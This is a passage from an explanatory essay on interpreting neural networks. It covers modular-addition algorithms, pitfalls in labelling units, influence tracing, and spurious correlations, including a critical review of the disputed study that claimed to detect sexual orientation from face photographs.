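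The pizza network compensated for its weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer on another. With one circle it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. The clock network, also with three circles, answered all of them correctly. Changing a network's attention strength or width could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once.

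### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

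A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but networks can do something similar with waves. Suppose one neuron's activity rises and falls twice over the 59 possible answers, with peaks near 0 and 30, and another's rises and falls three times, with peaks near 0, 20 and 39. Only answers near 0 activate both. More neurons, with peaks in other places, can pick out any answer in the same way.

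McCracken and colleagues found such wave-like neurons in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. After they renumbered the inputs to give every wave the same frequency, neurons from the different networks looked alike. They also calculated that, for 59 numbers, five random frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. The calculated number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically as more numbers are added, and the number used by trained networks of all three kinds grew in roughly the same way.

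The two papers are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of connections. Programmers can write this method with different data structures, which produces different machine code. Similarly, the clock and pizza networks narrow down the answer in the same general way but combine the two input numbers differently.

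The better description depends on what someone wants to predict. The abstract algorithm predicts how many frequencies a network will learn, while the pizza algorithm predicts which sums will get low scores. Even the pizza algorithm leaves out some of the mechanism. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked one layer's output for every input, which established what the layer does but not how.

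A more abstract description covers more networks, but it can become too general to be informative. At the extreme, saying that every network that adds correctly "runs an addition algorithm" only restates what the network does. McCracken and colleagues' shared algorithm is more informative because the prediction about frequencies could have been wrong.

### Using similarity to compare algorithms

Representational similarity can help identify shared algorithms if researchers know how similar two networks with the same algorithm should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) estimates this by making variants of each network. The variants differ from the original only in parts that don't affect how it does the task, so they should use the same algorithm. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other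 as to its own variants.

Researchers tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high on a scale where 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by similarity. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore detected both the exact algorithm and its broader type.

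On the two-name task described earlier, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families. However, the method requires knowing which parts of a network matter for the task. Sun and Toneva also define a shared algorithm relative to a level of abstraction, which researchers must still choose.

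### Similar inputs that activate a unit

To find out what a unit represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they have in common. This is Mill's Method of Agreement, which can mislead when an effect has more than one possible cause. A unit can respond to several unrelated things, and which of them appears among the top inputs depends on the inputs available.

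Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, the language model behind one of UNMASK's classifiers. A unit's top sentences in one dataset often seemed to share a single, simple theme, but its top sentences in another dataset could share a different one. The same was true of directions that combined several units.

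Suppose a unit responds to both legal disputes and football. Its top sentences would all be about disputes in a collection of court judgments and about football in a collection of match reports. Each collection would support a clear but incomplete explanation. Adding more court judgments would not help, because they would not be about football either. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to this narrowness of common datasets and partly to the way BERT arranges sentences internally. They recommend testing any explanation on several datasets.

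Sparse autoencoders should reduce the problem because their units are less likely to mix unrelated concepts, but they do not remove it. Lee and colleagues' refusal feature, which failed to generalise from chat data to web text, is a newer example of the same error.

Looking only at the strongest activations also hides what a unit does the rest of the time. A unit that responds strongly to football might respond weakly to many other subjects, and together those weaker responses could affect the model's output more than the strong one does. A better test is to state what the unit supposedly represents, use that to predict its activity on new and varied inputs, including some that should not activate it, and compare the predictions with the actual activity.

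Researchers used steering to test the persona features. Steering can show that a unit affects the output in a way that fits its label, but not that the label describes everything that activates the unit.

### Training examples that resemble an output

If a model outputs that a certain politician was born in Vienna, a search of its training data may find a page containing the same fact. The page caused the answer only if training without it would have made the answer less likely. The answer might have been just as likely without that page, because thousands of others may contain the fact or the model may have based the answer on the politician's Austrian name.

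Retraining a large model without each page in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient of the model's error on a training example and g₂ the gradient of its error on the output in question. One small training step on the example, with step size η, reduces the error on the output by about

η(g₁ · g₂).

Suppose a model has two weights and the output's gradient is (1, 2). A page that repeats the output almost word for word has a gradient of (0.1, 0.1), because the model already predicts it well. A page about other politicians has a gradient of (0, 2). Their dot products with the output's gradient are 0.3 and 4, so another step on the second page would reduce the error on the output about 13 times as much, even though the first page looks far more like the source.

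Tyler Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion parameters and a training collection of more than 160 billion tokens (words and parts of words). One approach was BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The other was a refined estimate based on gradients.

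BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding examples that made the model more likely to give the fact as its answer. Many of the influential examples stated the fact, but others only reinforced something general, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question calls for. The two kinds of result became more alike as models grew larger and trained on more text, so resemblance may be a better guide to influence in larger models.

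The researchers measured influence by giving the trained model an extra training step on the examples each method found. This is a real intervention, but it tests the effect of training on an example again at the end. The example might have had a much larger effect when the model first trained on it, or a much smaller one if the model would have learned the same thing from other examples. Testing whether the model would still give the answer without the example requires a different experiment, such as retraining a smaller model without that example and others like it.

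Subliminal learning, in which number sequences made a student model prefer cats, is an extreme case of influence without resemblance. A document can also resemble what a feature detects, and activate it, without having helped to create it, just as a horse detector can respond to a photograph it was never trained on. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues connected to their persona features may therefore not be the source of those features.

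## When does a model's correlation explain anything about the world?

A feature can drive a model's output even if it has nothing to do with the causes of what the model predicts, as the hospital did in the chest X-ray study. Finding out whether a feature is related to those causes requires evidence from outside the model. However, when machine learning researchers call a correlation spurious, they often mean that a model shouldn't use it.

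### Four standards for a correlation

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines how researchers make this judgement. Bell and Wang drew 200 papers at random from 713 search results on spurious correlations and shortcuts, kept the 49 relevant ones, and added 16 that other papers cited often. They each read and coded all 65 papers, then agreed on a set of themes. The papers relied less on formal definitions than on four practical standards, which Bell and Wang call frames: relevance, generalisability, human-likeness and harmfulness.

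Under the relevance frame, a model should use only what belongs to the task. One of the papers treats flowers as spurious for recognising insects, because a flower is not part of an insect. But insects visit flowers in most of the world, so the correlation could hold in new data, which is the test under the generalisability frame. Relevance also depends on who defines the task. ImageNet includes a photograph of an angler holding a tench. Its label is "tench", so only the fish counts as relevant. The angler might have described it as a picture of themselves, but ImageNet has no category for anglers, although it has one for scuba divers.

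No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so generalisability depends on which new data someone chooses. For example, the texture of an animal's fur identifies the animal in new photographs but not in a line drawing. Texture is also a poor feature under the human-likeness frame, because people recognise objects mainly by shape. Bell and Wang object to this frame because nobody has a complete account of how people see, and much of the research comes from a few rich Western societies. Developers of medical systems also often want them to outperform doctors, which may require features that doctors don't use.

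Judging a correlation by whether it is harmful can give a different result from judging it by whether a person would use it. Amazon's tool for screening job applicants ranked women's résumés lower because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. A prejudiced recruiter might do the same, so the tool could be human-like and still harmful. Using the source tag in the horse photographs to recognise horses harms nobody, but no person would do it.

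Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". That is a reasonable view of whether a model should use a correlation, but none of their four frames determines whether the correlation explains anything. A falling barometer passes all four tests even though it has no effect on the weather: it is relevant to forecasting storms, works in new places, has long guided human forecasters and does no harm.

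### Predicting sexual orientation from photographs

A dispute over photographs from a dating website shows what can happen when researchers move from prediction to explanation. *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used 35,326 photographs of white Americans who described themselves as gay or straight. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person of the same sex, the classifier picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges, who saw one photograph of each person, were right 61% and 54% of the time.

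Despite these figures, most of the people the classifier selects could be straight. In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men the classifier rates most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay and 53 straight.

Wang and Kosinski also noticed that the faces the classifier rated most likely to belong to gay people were less typical of their sex. The men had narrower jaws and longer noses, for example, while the women had larger jaws. The prenatal hormone theory predicts such a difference. It proposes that unusual exposure to androgens (male hormones) in the womb is a common cause of sexual orientation and face shape. A 2017 version of the paper claimed "strong support" for the theory, according to Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a critique written for a course on misleading uses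 of data.

The main rival explanation is that gay and straight people present themselves differently. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Given pairs of women, one gay and one straight, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on matters such as make-up, hair length and glasses, raised the figure to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%. Guessing by height, which people don't choose, was right 51% of the time.

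Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also questioned the evidence from face shape. A camera held slightly below the face makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. If straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, their jaws will look wider whatever their real shape. Wang and Kosinski had speculated that low exposure to androgens gave gay men sparser beards. Among young men in the survey, those attracted to men did have less facial hair, but among men in their forties there was no difference, which suggests that fashion also plays a role.

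The survey shows that presentation could account for the network's accuracy, but not that it does. The respondents were not the people in the photographs, so nobody could check whether the questions and the network classified the same people correctly. The Warwick study's comparison with tumour grade had a similar limit.

### Later tests

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. A classifier like Wang and Kosinski's scored 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, where 0.5 is guessing. Leuner then reduced each photograph to a grid of 5 × 5 pixels, which leaves no recognisable features. A classifier trained on these 25 patches of colour still scored 0.63 and 0.72, about the same as one that used only the positions and outlines of the facial features (0.62 and 0.72). Part of the colour classifier's accuracy may reflect where the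 people in the photographs came from, since Leuner did not control for race or country.

Other results count against simple versions of the rival explanation. When Leuner balanced the photographs so that half of each group had facial hair, the score for men stayed at about 0.67, and balancing for glasses made equally little difference. No single head angle had a correlation with orientation above 0.16. But when one feature is balanced, the others can still predict the label, and Leuner had already excluded photographs with the head turned or tipped far from the camera. In another test, three people changed features such as their glasses, make-up or camera angle to fit different stereotypes, and the classifiers gave both portraits of each person the same label, though three people are too few to show much.

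Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered more and more of each image until only a thin border of background remained. These pixels predicted orientation better than chance, and so did three numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel. Hormones in the womb don't act on the background of a photograph, so at least some of the information in such photographs comes from how people take or choose them. This doesn't show that the original network used the background, or that faces carry no information of their own.

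Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs between the groups but maintain that faces differ too. They point out that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. They add that their network originally learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, which should make it rely on fixed features.

Neither point is decisive. Camera angle changes the apparent outline of a face, and the network responds to the angle. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier used the same network's output to pick out faces turned to the right and made no mistakes on 576 images. The outline also proved less reliable than it had seemed. It predicted sexual orientation at least as well as any other part of the face in Wang and Kosinski's data, but was among the weakest predictors in Leuner's.

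Kosinski and Wang also make a weaker claim about hormones in their reply. They write that agreement with the theory does not prove it, and that the theory instead supports the validity of their findings. This reverses their 2017 argument, which used the classifier as evidence for the theory. Either argument might have some force alone, but using both would be circular.

Even a real difference in face shape would not show that hormones caused it. Calling Bullshit lists several other mechanisms, including genes that affect both face shape and sexual orientation, and an effect of orientation on diet and exercise, which can change the width of a face. It adds that this test could hardly have counted against the hormone theory, because if the faces had not differed, the theory's supporters could have said that prenatal hormones mainly affect behaviour. Several of the rival mechanisms would also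 make a difference in faces likely, so by the law of likelihood, finding one does little to favour the hormone theory over them.

Measuring faces in three dimensions under the same conditions would give better evidence, as Calling Bullshit recommends. A small result with human judges suggests why. In an early study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from online photographs, but with only 52% accuracy from photographs the men's friends had posted.

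There are doubts about the original data as well. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis in which the classifier scored below 0.57 after the analysts shuffled the order of the data. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis himself, and Leuner's results on separate photographs suggest that some prediction is still possible. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object more broadly that such studies strip a social phenomenon of its context. People choose a dating photograph partly to signal who they are, so a classifier can detect that signal correctly without finding anything about their biology.

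### Evidence for the link

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a neural network is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many people blame the network's opacity instead. Sullivan compares Wang and Kosinski's classifier with a network that recognises skin cancer. Both are opaque, but dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the skin cancer network can add to what they understand. There is no comparable evidence connecting the shape of a face with sexual orientation.

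Sullivan's account fits the dispute well. A complete record of the classifier's computations might show that it responds to wide jaws, but not whether the jaws look wide because of hormones or the camera. Sullivan looks outside the model for what would justify the conclusion, much as Norton holds that background facts justify an inductive inference.

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that her claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding. In their view, explaining why a phenomenon occurs, rather than just grasping something about it, also requires understanding the network.

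The skin lesion network supports their objection. The link between a mole's appearance and cancer was as well established for that network as for any other, but the network relied on surgeons' ink marks instead. Evidence for a link always concerns particular features, so one can't tell whether it applies to a model without knowing which features the model uses. Sullivan partly allows for this by requiring some high-level knowledge of what the model picks out, though not of every computation. The remaining disagreement is over how much knowledge is enough, which probably depends on how many other features could produce the same predictions.

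### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Sullivan's standard is hardest to apply when nobody can say what the feature is. Engineers can make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and many had regarded such errors as meaningless quirks of the network.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a category at random and altered the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the picture as that category. They then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as ships and frogs as cats.

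The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The visible dogs and frogs could not have taught it anything useful, because the new labels were random. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also predicted the correct labels for unaltered pictures.

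In a second version of the experiment, every category received the next category's label, so a network relying on the content people can see would always give the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

These features predict labels in new pictures, so in one sense they generalise, but they fail the human-likeness frame completely. It is hard to judge whether they are relevant because nobody knows what they are. *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (Buckner, 2020) proposes that some of them may be artefacts, which arise from the way a network processes its data, while others may be real patterns that people cannot perceive. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of how a camera handles light. An astronomer would be wrong to take it for an object in the sky. But someone who knows how flares form can use one to work out roughly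 where the sun was, so an artefact can still be informative.

If a network predicted a disease from a real but invisible pattern in tissue, scientists would have a reason to study that pattern. If the network's own processing produced the pattern, studying the tissue would waste their time.

Later work suggests that some adversarial examples carry predictive features, while others only exploit a flaw in a single network. In a 2019 response to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them, with labels changed as in the Ilyas experiment, learned nothing that helped it classify ordinary pictures.

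In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether predictive features that people cannot see remain useful under other kinds of training. These features were useful to networks that learned from labels, but much less useful to networks that learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. Features that people can see remained useful under both kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are more like shortcuts specific to one method of training.

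That result makes the artefact account more plausible for these pictures, but it doesn't settle the matter. A training method can leave a real pattern unused, and a pattern can be real without being about the objects in the picture. If most of the cat photographs in a collection came from one website that compressed its files in a particular way, traces of the compression would predict "cat" in every new photograph from that website. The traces would be a real property of the files but wouldn't explain anything about cats.

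### When a real cause makes a bad shortcut

In the cases so far, it was unclear whether the feature was causally connected to what the model predicted. A Harvard Medical School study published in December 2025 describes a feature that is causally connected and can still mislead. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers tested four models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides, on 20 types of cancer. In about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, accuracy differed between groups of patients defined by race, gender or age. For instance, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men.

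Uneven numbers of training slides explained only part of this, because some gaps remained where the groups were similar in size. The researchers also pointed to differences in how common each cancer is, and to mutations in the genes that drive it. The models seem to detect signs of these mutations on the slide and use them to diagnose the cancer. This works less well in populations where the mutations are rarer.

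Such a mutation helps to cause the cancer in the patients who have it, so it belongs in an explanation of their disease. It fails as a general sign of that cancer because other patients develop the same cancer without it, which is an example of what Mill called the plurality of causes. Whether the mutation is a core or a spurious feature therefore depends on the task. A model should use the mutation when the task is to choose a drug that acts on it, but a model that relies on it to identify which cancer a patient has will miss the patients whose cancer arose differently.

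The same applies to demographic information. Pathologists don't expect to be able to read a patient's age or race from a slide, but Kun-Hsing Yu, who led the study, says the models extract this information and rely on patterns linked to it. Age can be a good predictor of cancer, and a model working without a doctor could use it without a problem, but a doctor who also takes age into account may count it twice. Suppose a patient's age multiplies the odds of a certain cancer by four. If the model's score already includes that factor, a doctor who adjusts for age again will multiply the odds by 16.

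The researchers then retrained the models to rely more on differences between cancers and less on differences between demographic groups, and the gaps in accuracy shrank by about 88%. This supports Yu's claim that the demographic patterns caused the errors. But the retraining changed two things at once, and learning to distinguish the cancers better might have reduced the gaps by itself.

### The appeal of a single cause

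The people who judge these explanations may also be biased. *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments on how people choose between causal explanations. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both, or two other diseases could each explain one. Other things being equal, participants preferred the single disease.

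That preference is often sensible. If each of the three diseases affects one alien in 100, independently of the others, the single disease is 100 times as likely as the other two together. But if the single disease affects one in 100 and each of the others affects one in five, one alien in 25 will have both of the others, which makes the pair four times as likely as the single disease.

Lombrozo set simpler explanations against more probable ones by telling participants how common the diseases were. Participants needed disproportionately strong evidence from those probabilities before they favoured two diseases over one. Those who chose an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was.

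Her participants were diagnosing aliens, so the experiments don't show that researchers who evaluate models make the same mistake. But the hormone theory does have the kind of appeal she describes, because it attributes jaws, beards, skin tone and sexual orientation to one cause. The rival explanation combines glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angles. These are all common, and a preference for one cause is most likely to mislead when the alternative is a combination of common causes.

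Critics of the theory also appeal to simplicity. Calling Bullshit describes grooming as the more parsimonious explanation because everyone already knows that people groom themselves differently, whereas the hormone theory requires an effect that nobody has established. The two sides measure simplicity differently. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people care less about the total number of causes in an explanation than about how many of them are left unexplained. By that measure, glasses, make-up and camera angles might count as a single cause if they all follow from how people want to appear to a partner. Simplicity then doesn't clearly favour either side. It would help to know how probable each explanation is, the kind of information that changed the minds of Lombrozo's participants, but nobody has those figures for the hormone theory.
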